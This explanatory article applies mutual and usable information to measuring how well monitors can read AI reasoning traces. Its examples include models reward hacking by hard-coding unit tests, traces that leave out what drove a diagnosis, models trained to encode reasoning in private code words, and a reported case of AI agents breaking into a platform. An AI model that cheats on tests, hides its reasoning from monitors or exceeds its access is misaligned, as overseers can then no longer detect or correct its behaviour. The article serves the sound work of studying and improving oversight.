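# Measuring how much task-relevant information a reasoning trace carries for a given decoder

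## Reasoning traces, monitors and the information a trace carries

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before it gives its final answer or takes an action. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes reasoning models, which produce such text, as showing their working, so that a user can read both the answer and the route the model took to it. Developers also read traces, hoping to notice when a model is about to do something it should not. Whether this works depends partly on the reader, since one reader may understand text that another cannot. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure the information in a trace relative to a chosen decoder, meaning a model or person that reads the trace and tries to predict something from it.

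A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model's answer can draw on both the user's prompt and its own trace. Nearly all frontier models use the Transformer architecture, in which the computation for any single token passes through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the trace, which the model uses as working memory. The model can complete shorter chains in its activations, the numerical states inside the network, regardless of what it then writes.

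The example used below comes from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a model a coding task and two unit tests, which are small checks that a program returns the right result for a given input, and held back a third test. The model earned its reward by passing the two visible tests, which it could do with either a general solution or a hard-coded one. For example, if the task is to write a function that squares a number, the visible tests might check that 3 gives 9 and 5 gives 25. A general solution multiplies the input by itself. A hard-coded one returns 9 for 3 and 25 for 5, but doesn't work for other inputs. Both pass the visible tests, but the hard-coded one fails the hidden test.

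X is the prompt, here the task and the two visible tests. Z is the trace, O is the output (the program), and Y is the target a decoder has to predict, here whether the program hard-codes the tests. The model writes Z after reading X, and writes O after reading X and Z. Y is a fact about the program, so the trace affects Y only through the program.

A monitor is a decoder used for oversight. It takes the prompt and the trace and returns a probability for each value of Y. In the coding experiment, the monitor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. It read the prompt and the trace, but not the program, and gave a verdict of "hack" or "genuine solution". In deployment, when the monitor raises a flag, the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one, or send it for closer review.

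### Why developers rely on traces and expect them to get worse

A monitor can judge a three-line function by reading the code, but the actions of an agent that works for hours are much harder to judge without the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covered 24 test environments and found that in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the trace than with only the actions and final outputs. Part of the reason is that misbehaving models often write down their intentions. Korbak and colleagues cite traces containing phrases like "Let's hack". They give two reasons to expect this to continue: models need to reason in text on hard tasks, and they tend to do so on easier ones too.

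Some companies already monitor reasoning traces routinely. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors traces to catch reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) in its frontier models and other misbehavior in the agents it deploys internally. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running.

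Both grounds can fail, though. Training normally rewards the final answer and not the trace, so the trace takes whatever form helps the model reach a rewarded answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that the monitor then uses the trace for a purpose it wasn't trained for. Nothing in that training protects details that only a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues (2025) worried that heavier reinforcement learning would pull traces away from readable English, that scoring the traces directly would make them stop reflecting how the model decides, and that new architectures would let models reason without text.

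In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on instructions about their own traces, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. No model complied more than 15.4% of the time, which suggested that models would also struggle to hide their reasoning on purpose. OpenAI's view had changed by November, when its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that better base models and some architectural changes improve what a model can do with no trace, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase its control over the trace it writes. The paper describes these measures as imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

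GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, already fits that expectation. In its system card, OpenAI acknowledges "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as Davies and Bearman note. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra mathematics problems and allowed it no written working. It solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, finds that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

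### Does the model need the trace, and can the monitor use it?

People who worry about reasoning traces tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether the model's output causally depends on the trace, in which case the trace is load-bearing. Researchers can test this by altering the trace and checking whether the output changes. The second is whether a monitor can extract the same information from the trace as the model does.

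The coding case shows that a trace can be informative to a monitor without being load-bearing, and the reverse. A model might already be going to hard-code the tests once it has read the prompt, so that it would write the same program with no trace, and still write "I'll just return the expected values" in its trace. That trace is not load-bearing, but any monitor that can read English will catch the cheating. Or the model might need to work through the problem in a private shorthand to get the program right, in which case the trace is load-bearing but gives the monitor no information.

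There is evidence that a model can need its trace to reach an answer and still leave out facts that influenced that answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues had argued in 2025 that monitoring fails when the model did not need the trace and the text rationalizes an answer it had already computed, and that a trace becomes monitorable once the model does need it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on a hard medical-diagnosis task in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They counted a trace as necessary when the model, answering directly, had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis. They then compared how often the model reached that diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. Among correct answers with a necessary trace, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19%, and one clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost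 never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues' explanation is that a model can need the trace for one part of a task and not for another. It might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units step by step, and then take the patient's sex into account in a single pass at the end. On this account the traces contain no hidden code, and the influence of the patient's sex may never have been written down. A monitor asked what drove the diagnosis still fails. Knowing that the model needed the trace would have given the monitor's operator false confidence. The result comes from four open models on benign tasks, and it doesn't show that a model could plan something elaborate and dangerous without leaving signs of it. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for.

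A gap in the trace is also not always a problem, because a trace's usefulness to a monitor depends on the monitor's own knowledge and abilities. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2×2=4. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can multiply small numbers can still follow it.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

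Putting a number on the second question takes some information theory, starting with a way to score predictions. Log loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened, and lower is better. Suppose a monitor reads a trace and assigns a probability of one half to hard-coding. If the program does hard-code the tests, the monitor's log loss is −log₂(½), which is 1 bit. If the monitor had assigned one quarter, the loss would be 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 90% has a loss of only about 0.15 bits when it is right, but about 3.3 bits when it is wrong, because the monitor assigned just 10% to the actual outcome.

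Entropy is the lowest average log loss achievable by someone who knows only how often each outcome occurs. If half of all programs hard-code the tests, the best prediction is always 50%, and the entropy is 1 bit. If only one program in ten does, the best prediction is always 10%. The log loss is then 3.3 bits on the program that hard-codes the tests and 0.15 on each of the other nine, for an average of about 0.47. The entropy is lower in the second case because the outcome is easier to predict.

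Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one thing lowers the entropy of another. It is written I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y) is the entropy of the target and H(Y|Z) is the entropy that remains once the trace is known. In the case where half of the programs hard-code the tests, suppose that half of the traces dwell on the specific test values. Programs hard-code the tests after 90% of the traces that dwell on those values and after 10% of the traces that don't. Seeing either kind of trace lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Because the monitor also sees the prompt, X, the relevant quantity is usually the information the trace adds to the prompt, written I(Y;Z|X).

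The same calculation works with the program itself as the target, though a high score there does not prove that the model needs the trace to solve the task. Anwar and colleagues point out in their information-theoretic paper that if the model does need the trace, the mutual information between trace and output must be above zero, but that it can also be above zero when the trace merely contains excerpts of the output.

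### The encrypted message

Mutual information has a more basic defect as a measure of what a monitor can learn, which is that it ignores limits on the monitor's computation. The standard illustration, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), is encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Suppose the opponent will attack on Monday or Tuesday with equal probability, and the message contains the order. Before anyone looks at the message, the entropy of the attack day is 1 bit. An observer with unlimited computation can break the cipher and read the order, which reduces the entropy to zero. The mutual information between the message and the attack day is therefore 1 bit, the same as if the opponent had sent the order in plain text.

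To an analyst with ordinary computers and no key, the encrypted message looks like noise. The analyst's best forecast is still 50–50, so the log loss is 1 bit with or without the message.

Xu and colleagues make the point clearer with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. The analyst then has everything needed to decrypt the message except the computing power. (The sender has to mix random padding into the order, or the analyst could encrypt "Monday" and "Tuesday" with the public key and see which one matches.) If someone gives the analyst the decrypted message, the analyst's loss drops from 1 bit to zero. Mutual information does not increase, because the data processing inequality guarantees that no computation performed on a message can raise its mutual information with anything else. Mutual information is therefore the right measure for an engineer who wants to know the capacity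 of a communication channel, but the wrong one for someone who has to act on the message by Monday.

A monitor may be unable to use the information in a reasoning trace. If a model wrote its traces in a private code, they could have as much mutual information with its behavior as traces in clear English, so a developer who tracked only mutual information would not notice the problem. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, make the same point without a code, using a text in French and readers who know only English. They also describe a trace with encoded hints for passing difficult unit tests. A model that can decode the hints may pass far more often than one that cannot, even though both have read the same words. A measure must take the decoder into account to capture that difference. Usable information,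 proposed by Xu and colleagues, does so by counting only the improvement in prediction that a limited class of decoders can achieve.

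## Usable information: the definition and a worked example

Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to the set of decoders an observer can use, which they call a predictive family and write as V. Each decoder in the family returns a probability for every possible value of the target, either from some evidence, such as a reasoning trace, or from no evidence. The family might be every program that finishes within a minute, or every possible setting of the weights in a particular neural network. For the analyst who intercepted the encrypted order, the family contains no program that breaks RSA.

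V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the family can achieve. H_V(Y) is the V-entropy of the target when the decoder has no evidence, and H_V(Y|Z) is the V-entropy when it reads the trace. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

In the coding example where half of the programs hard-code the tests, the traces carry about 0.53 bits of mutual information. All of it is usable for a family that includes a decoder that makes the best possible forecast from each trace, but none of it is usable for a family whose decoders can't read the traces.

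If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. Other families give other familiar statistics. Xu and colleagues show, for example, that V-information for a family of linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise is the amount of variance the regression explains.

### The option of ignoring the trace

Xu and colleagues require the family to meet one condition, which they call optional ignorance. If any decoder in the family can produce a given forecast, the family must also contain a decoder that produces that forecast whatever the evidence. An observer can therefore do at least as well with the trace as without it, by ignoring it if necessary, so V-information is never negative. It is zero if the trace and the target are independent. A neural network can ignore an input by setting the weights on that input to zero. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges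 for Machines*, note that networks with no frozen parameters easily meet the condition, and that human learners do too.

Usable information measures what the best decoder in the family can extract from the trace, even if most readers would get it wrong. Suppose a model's traces describe the program as a general solution exactly when it hard-codes the tests, and as hard-coded exactly when it is general. A decoder trained on enough examples would learn to reverse the text, so the traces contain a full bit of usable information for any family that includes such a decoder. A monitor that takes the traces literally might put 90% on the wrong verdict every time, for a loss of 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing 50–50. High V-information is therefore useful to a developer who can train a monitor on labeled cases, but might mean little for one who can't.

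### What the trace adds to the prompt

Like mutual information, usable information has a conditional form for a monitor that also sees the prompt:

I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z)

This is the best achievable loss from the prompt alone, minus the best achievable loss from the prompt and the trace together. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to study what language models' internal layers encode about grammar. The usual method was to train one small classifier on a layer and another on a baseline, such as word identity, and subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. That method penalizes a layer for lacking what the baseline already supplies. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a layer that encoded only the exceptions would score below word identity, even though it supplied exactly what word identity lacks.

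Hewitt and colleagues fix this by giving the baseline to both classifiers. In ELMo, an early language model, the old method measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in one layer and 0.16 in the next. The new method measured 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the apparent drop.

The same problem arises with traces. Suppose a prompt lists four metals in random order as options A to D, the target is the letter of the right one, and the trace ends with "so it must be copper". A decoder that can't solve the problem has a loss of 2 bits from the prompt alone. Its loss from the trace alone is also 2 bits, because copper could have any of the four letters. Subtracting these gives zero. But a decoder with both texts can find copper in the list and get the letter right, so the conditional score is 2 bits. (This trace simply states the answer, and whether it deserves full credit for that depends on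 the choice of baseline.)

Optional ignorance has to be stricter when the decoder also sees the prompt. For every way of using the prompt, the family must include a decoder that uses the prompt in that way and ignores the trace. A decoder that always gives the same forecast is not enough, because it ignores the prompt too. Hewitt and colleagues prove that the conditional score is never negative when the family meets the stricter condition.

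### Scoring a single trace

V-information is an average over a whole distribution of cases. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, added a score for individual cases, called pointwise V-information. It takes the decoder in the family that does best on average without the evidence and the one that does best on average with it, and compares the probabilities they assign to what actually happened. For a trace z that follows a prompt x, the score is:

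log₂(probability of y given x and z) − log₂(probability of y given x)

If the trace raises the decoder's probability for the true outcome from 25% to 50%, the score is 1 bit. The average score over all cases is the V-information.

A single trace can have a negative score even though the average cannot. If a trace lowers the probability of the true outcome from 50% to 10%, its score is −2.3 bits. The decoder can still be right when the score is negative, for example if its confidence in the correct verdict falls from 90% to 70%. Ethayarajh and colleagues scored a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset labels ungrammatical, scored −3.5 bits. They found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences had the wrong label. A very negative score on a trace is likewise a reason to check both the trace and the label.

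The score also depends on the dataset that the trace comes from. Suppose a decoder reads a trace and assigns 90% probability to the program hard-coding its tests, and the program does hard-code them. If half the programs in the dataset do so, the trace scores 0.85 bits. If only one in ten does, and the decoder still ends up at 90%, the same trace scores 3.17 bits, because the decoder started at 10% instead of 50%.

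The average score on a subset of cases shows how well a decoder fitted to all the cases does on that subset, which is not the same as the subset's V-information. For example, if a developer averages over only the hardest coding tasks, a decoder fitted only to those tasks might extract more information than the average shows.

### A four-option question

Three decoders read the same trace for a question with four options. Decoders A and B can't solve the question from the prompt alone, so each starts with a 25% probability on the correct option. After reading the trace, A's probability rises to 90%, but B's rises only to 40% because B can use less of the reasoning. Decoder C, a stronger model, starts at 80% and ends at 95%.

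| Decoder | Probability without trace | Probability with trace | Log loss without trace (bits) | Log loss with trace (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

A and B have the same loss without the trace, so their gains differ only because they use the trace differently. C predicts best with the trace but gains the least, because its loss was already low without it. A developer who chose a monitor by its gain would pick A, which predicts worse than C. To compare how well monitors predict, the developer should use the loss with the trace. The gain shows how much worse a given decoder would predict without the trace.

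Real models show the same pattern. In a paper on steganography (hiding information in ordinary-looking text), Anwar and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write traces for test questions, then had a model rewrite them with the numbers in words. The 14-billion model and a smaller, 3-billion one then had to answer immediately, with or without the trace. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the smaller model went from 30% correct without the trace to 62% with it, and the larger one from 44% to 70%. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, the smaller model went from 15% to 93% and the larger one from 32% to 92%. The smaller model gained more on both tests, though it still finished behind the larger one on MMLU-Pro. Anwar and colleagues attribute its larger gains to its weaker performance without the trace.

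### Why a stronger family can have a lower score

Adding decoders to a family can lower its V-entropies, with or without the trace, but cannot raise them, because the best decoder in the larger family is at least as good as the best in the original. The score is the difference between the entropies without and with the trace, so it can rise or fall as decoders are added.

If the table's probabilities hold for every question in a large set, they give an example of the score rising and then falling as the family becomes stronger. A family containing only B scores 0.68 bits. Adding A leaves the baseline at 2 bits but cuts the loss with the trace to 0.15, so the score rises to 1.85. Adding C as well cuts the baseline to 0.32 and the loss with the trace to 0.07, so the score falls to 0.25.

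Ethayarajh and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that a dataset is at least as easy for a larger family as for a smaller one. Their baseline contains no input, so it is the same for both families if both can model how often each label occurs. The larger family's improvement over that baseline is then at least as large as the smaller family's. This guarantee no longer holds when the baseline includes the prompt, because a stronger family can predict more of the answers without the trace.

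The relation to mutual information changes in the same way. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, states that usable information is less than mutual information when the decoder family is limited. This is true in the setting of Ethayarajh and colleagues, except when the two are equal, because the baseline there is the ordinary entropy of the labels and a limited decoder that reads the input can do no better than an unlimited one.

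When the baseline includes the prompt, usable information can be higher than mutual information. The answer to a math problem follows from the problem, so an observer with unlimited computation has no uncertainty left before reading the trace. The mutual information I(Y;Z|X) between the correct answer and the trace, given the problem, is therefore zero. Yet the trace raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8k from 32% to 92%. An encrypted trace can carry a full bit of mutual information and no usable information, so neither quantity bounds the other.

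In their information-theoretic paper on monitorability, Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information I(Y;Z|X) in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). They point out that a practical monitor may gain less than this because it can't extract the information in the trace. Its gain can also exceed the limit, as the GSM8k result shows, because the ideal monitor already extracts everything it can from the prompt and the practical one does not.

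### Direction and rewriting

Usable information, unlike mutual information, is not symmetric. Mutual information is symmetric because the trace reduces uncertainty about the output by exactly as much as the output reduces uncertainty about the trace. Xu and colleagues point to one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, as far as cryptographers know, infeasible to reverse. If a trace names two large prime numbers and the output is their product, a decoder that can multiply will predict the output from the trace, but recovering the primes from the output would require factoring a large number. Similarly, a model might be able to write a plausible trace for any answer it is shown, but this does not mean that a monitor can predict answers from traces, so the measurement has to run from the trace to the target.

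Usable information also violates the data processing inequality, so rewriting a trace can increase it. Anwar and colleagues tested this in the steganography paper. They trained a model to track a series of coin flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. These traces raised the model's own accuracy by 51 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of a model that had not learned the code by only about 4. The researchers then trained a small model to paraphrase the traces so that the second model could use them, which increased the second model's gain to 48 points. A paraphraser without that training goal left the gain at about 5 points.

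A monitor's operator could therefore improve monitoring by having a paraphraser translate traces before the monitor reads them. However, the improved score measures the information in the paraphrase, not in the original trace. A capable enough paraphraser might solve the problem itself and include the solution, so the score would partly reflect its own work. To separate the paraphraser's contribution from the trace's, the operator could give the paraphraser the prompt without the trace and measure how much its text helps the monitor.

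Whether rewriting a reasoning trace makes it more useful depends on the decoder. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) compares the internal representations of neural networks and finds that two representations can look different to a rigid observer but identical to a more flexible one. Similarly, translating a trace adds no usable information for a decoder that could already read the original.

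Text can also become more useful to one class of readers but not another without anyone intending it. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million Etsy product listings, using an AI agent's decision to select a product as the target. Listings from after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more machine-usable information about that decision than earlier ones, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change for them. The data are observational, and the researchers can't tell whether sellers wrote for machines on purpose or copied listings that sold well.

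### When a prompted model does worse with the trace

Developers often build a monitor by prompting an existing model, with no further training. A single prompted model is not a family with optional ignorance, since it may not disregard an unhelpful trace even when told to. Its score can therefore be negative on average, not just for individual traces.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, adapted the pointwise score to prompted models. They gave a model one prompt with example inputs and their labels, and another with only the labels, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct label. On the grammar dataset that includes "Cynthia chewed", GPT-3 was right 72% of the time. Its average score was +1.16 bits when it was right and −7.68 bits when it was wrong, which works out to about −1.3 bits overall. By this measure, the sentences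 hurt the model on average even though it was usually right, because it was so confident when it was wrong. The overall average was positive, between about 0.1 and 0.9 bits, on the three other datasets for which Lu and colleagues break down GPT-3's results this way.

Anwar and colleagues found a similar effect with traces. They enciphered some GSM8k traces with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The 14-billion-parameter model got 32% of the problems right with no trace and 28% with a fully enciphered one. To restore optional ignorance, the researchers take the better of the two accuracies as the result with the trace, so they report a gain of zero rather than −4 points. That makes sense if the operator can test the monitor on labeled cases and withhold traces that lower its accuracy. An operator who will give the monitor every trace needs the raw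 figure.

### Replacing log loss with accuracy or recall

Log loss requires each decoder to give a probability for every possible answer. Anwar and colleagues note that comparing these probabilities across language models is unreliable, partly because the probabilities are sensitive to style. For example, one model might put most of its probability on "B" and another on "The answer is B", although both mean the same thing. People who oversee AI systems also tend to care about accuracy, or about recall, the share of bad cases that a monitor catches.

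Anwar and colleagues therefore define generalised V-information, which lets the user choose a utility function u(y,c), the value of response c when the truth is y. The score is the highest expected utility that any decoder in the family can reach with the prompt and the trace, minus the highest that any decoder in the family can reach with the prompt alone. If the response is a probability forecast and the utility is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth, the score is ordinary V-information. If the utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the gain in accuracy. The score is still never negative, provided the family has optional ignorance.

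The user gains a score that works with any model that can give an answer, in units that an operator understands. However, scores with different utilities are no longer on a common scale, and the choice of utility can change how decoders rank. If the three decoders in the table sample their answers according to their probabilities, A gains 65 percentage points and B and C gain 15 each, so B and C tie. If each decoder instead gives its most likely answer, and B spreads the rest of its probability evenly, then A and B both go from a one-in-four guess to the right answer and C gains nothing.

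Accuracy also misses changes in confidence that do not change the answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes over a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth pass, usable information on held-out examples was at its lowest for every model, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had become less certain of correct labels well before they started to get them wrong. A similar drop for a monitor could be an early warning that traces are becoming harder to read.

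The loss of detail is worst when bad behavior is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 programs hard-code the tests. Twenty of the 100 traces look suspicious, and 8 of the hard-coded programs come from those 20. Without traces, the most accurate policy is to call every program genuine, which is right 90% of the time. The most accurate policy with traces is the same, because only 40% of the suspicious traces lead to hard-coded programs. The traces therefore don't improve accuracy, although they reduce log loss by about 0.14 bits per program.

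Switching to recall does not solve the problem, because a decoder that flags every program has perfect recall without reading anything. The user has to decide how heavily to penalize false alarms. Suppose catching a hard-coded program earns 1 point and each false alarm loses a quarter of a point. Without traces, flagging everything would lose 12.5 points, so the best policy is to flag nothing and score zero. With traces, the user can flag the 20 suspicious programs, catch 8, raise 12 false alarms and score 5 points. If each false alarm loses a full point, flagging those 20 loses 4 points, so the best policy is again to flag nothing and the traces add no value.

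## Choosing what to predict and which decoder reads the trace

Researchers must choose a prediction target and a decoder before they can compute a usable-information score. The same traces can score high under one pair of choices and zero under another. The target can be the model's output, the correct answer, or an attribute of the output, such as whether a program hard-codes its tests. The decoder can be the model that wrote the trace, a monitor with a fixed prompt, a decoder trained to predict the target, or a person.

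### The output, the correct answer or an attribute

The model's output and the correct answer are different targets only when the model makes a mistake. Suppose a question has four options and C is right, but the model reasons its way to B. A decoder starts with 25% on each option. After reading the trace, it puts 90% on B and divides the rest equally. The trace scores 1.85 bits if the target is the model's output, but −2.9 bits if the target is the correct answer, because the decoder's probability for C fell from 25% to about 3.3%.

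The correct answer is a suitable target to predict for someone who wants to know whether the reasoning helps solve the problem. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2025), for example, measures the information gained at each step of a trace. But a high score does not show that the reasoning is valid, because a decoder can still get full credit by reading the right number from the end of a faulty derivation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school math problems often come with invalid traces, especially on the harder problems.

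Predicting the model's output suits someone who wants to know what the model will do, whether or not it is correct. The output is also the natural target when nobody knows what misbehavior to look for. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues point out that developers can't label examples of a problem they haven't anticipated. Developers can still encourage traces that carry as much information as possible about the output, since most misbehavior would show up there. However, most of the information in a long output is irrelevant to safety. A trace that determines the variable names in a 200-line program might carry dozens of bits about the output, but it can carry at most one bit, on average, about whether the program cheats, because that is a yes-or-no question.

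An attribute of the output is closest to what a monitor's operator cares about, but it needs labels. In the coding experiment, the hidden third test provides them. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, Guan, Wang and colleagues get labels from coding tasks that are impossible to do honestly, so if the tests pass, the model must have subverted them. A score on one attribute may not carry over to another, so an operator who worries about both cheating and data leaks needs two sets of labels.

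Researchers can also ask the decoder to predict the model's output on a different input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then tried to predict what each of the 18 would say about a similar patient. They always saw the original answer, so an explanation could help only by conveying something more about how the model decides, such as how much weight it gives to age.

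The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The result held when Mayne and colleagues used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. However, in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, given a choice between four men and four women in the path of a car, let the car go straight and cited a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

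### How much an ideal monitor can gain

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues use information theory to work out how much a trace could help predict attributes of the output. They assume the causal graph X → Z, (X,Z) → O, (X,O) → Y.

They then compare two ideal monitors. Both know the exact probability of everything the model might write and can judge any output perfectly. One reads only the prompt, and the other reads the prompt and the trace. The uplift, δ, is the difference in their accuracy. It can't be negative, and the upper bound mentioned earlier is

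δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X))

with the information in nats.

The proof starts with a single prompt and trace. An ideal monitor picks the most probable label, so its expected accuracy is that label's probability. Reading the trace changes the forecast, and the highest probability can rise by no more than the total change across all labels. Pinsker's inequality limits that total change to √(2·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the extra log loss the monitor would incur by keeping its old forecast when the new one is right. Averaged over all prompts and traces, KL equals I(Y;Z|X). The average of √(2·KL) is at most the square root of the average of 2·KL, which gives the bound.

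If a trace carries I nats about the attribute, reading it can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(I/2). For 0.02 nats, that is 10 percentage points. The looser bound √(2I) allows 20 points because it limits the total change in the label probabilities. Those probabilities sum to one, so any rise in one comes with an equal fall across the others, and the highest can grow by at most half the total change.

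The tighter bound can be close to the actual uplift. In the earlier example where half of the programs hard-code the tests and the trace moves the forecast to 90% or 10%, accuracy rises by 40 points, from 50% to 90%. The traces carry about 0.37 nats, so the original bound allows an uplift of 86 points and the tighter bound allows 43. But when only 10 programs in 100 hard-coded the tests, the traces carried about 0.10 nats and did not improve accuracy at all, although the tighter bound allowed an uplift of 22 points. A low value of I(Y;Z|X) therefore rules out a large uplift for an ideal monitor, but a high value doesn't guarantee any uplift.

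Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. If both values of a yes-or-no attribute are equally likely given the prompt, an ideal monitor needs at least 0.12 bits from the trace to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% takes almost as much extra information as going from 70% to 90%.

### Information about the output can be about the wrong thing

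A trace can be highly informative about a program without revealing whether it cheats. The paper makes this precise by splitting the information about the output in two:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The left side is the information the trace carries about the output beyond what the prompt provides. The first term on the right is the information it carries about the attribute, and the last term is the information it carries about the rest of the output once the attribute is known. The equation follows from calculating the information the trace carries about the output and the attribute together in two ways, starting with either one. When the output comes first, the attribute adds nothing, because the trace affects the attribute only through the output.

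Suppose a program either cheats by hard-coding the tests or doesn't, and independently uses either a loop or recursion, with all four combinations equally likely. A trace that reveals only the choice between a loop and recursion carries one bit about the output, but that bit doesn't help even an ideal monitor detect cheating. A trace that reveals only whether the program will hard-code the tests also carries one bit about the output, and it lets the monitor tell every time whether the program cheats.

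Neither term on the right can be negative, so a trace with no information about the output has none about any attribute of the output. This is why Anwar and colleagues call information about the output necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. An earlier workshop version, *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, says that the trace has to encode enough information about the attribute and the monitor has to be able to extract that information.

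Some attributes are easier to predict from a trace than others. Anwar and colleagues compare an ideal monitor that reads the trace with one that reads the finished output. The first does much worse only if the trace leaves many outputs possible and the attribute depends on which of them the model writes. The plan usually shows whether a response will contain any code. The trace may even reveal a finer detail, such as whether a program will use a particular library, by naming the library. But a trace could describe a correct recursive algorithm without showing whether the program will run out of stack memory and crash. That might depend on how the code passes a large matrix to a function, which is settled only when the model writes the code.

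### When the answer never varies

I(O;Z|X) can be zero even when a model needs its trace, although Anwar and colleagues' remark that it must be above zero is often true. Suppose a model always multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly when it writes out its working, and never does when it has to answer at once. For a given pair of numbers, its traces may differ in wording and method, but they all end in the same product. The prompt therefore already determines the output, which leaves no uncertainty for the trace to remove, so I(O;Z|X) is exactly zero.

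Usable information is large in the same case. If the model gives the right product a probability of 0.1% when it has to answer immediately and 99% after its own trace, the trace carries about 10 bits of usable information for that model. A smaller model that can follow written multiplication but can't do it unaided might gain just as much.

The remark fails because the two quantities involve different comparisons. Researchers test whether a model needs its trace by comparing runs with a trace to runs without one. I(O;Z|X) compares each trace with the other traces the model might have written for the same prompt, so the model always has a trace. The remark holds when different traces lead to different answers. If 80% of the model's traces led to the right product and the rest led to the same wrong one, I(O;Z|X) would be 0.72 bits.

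A value of I(O;Z|X) near zero doesn't show that the model could do without its trace. On any task with a single right answer, the value also tends toward zero as the model becomes more reliable, even if the model still depends on its trace as much as ever.

As with the GSM8k problems, a limited monitor can also learn from a trace that adds nothing for an ideal one. If a model hard-codes the tests every time it sees a certain prompt, an ideal monitor can predict this from the prompt, but a real monitor might not know until it reads "I'll just return the expected values". Anwar and colleagues write in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that a trace with no information beyond the prompt can't help with monitoring, but this is true only for ideal monitors.

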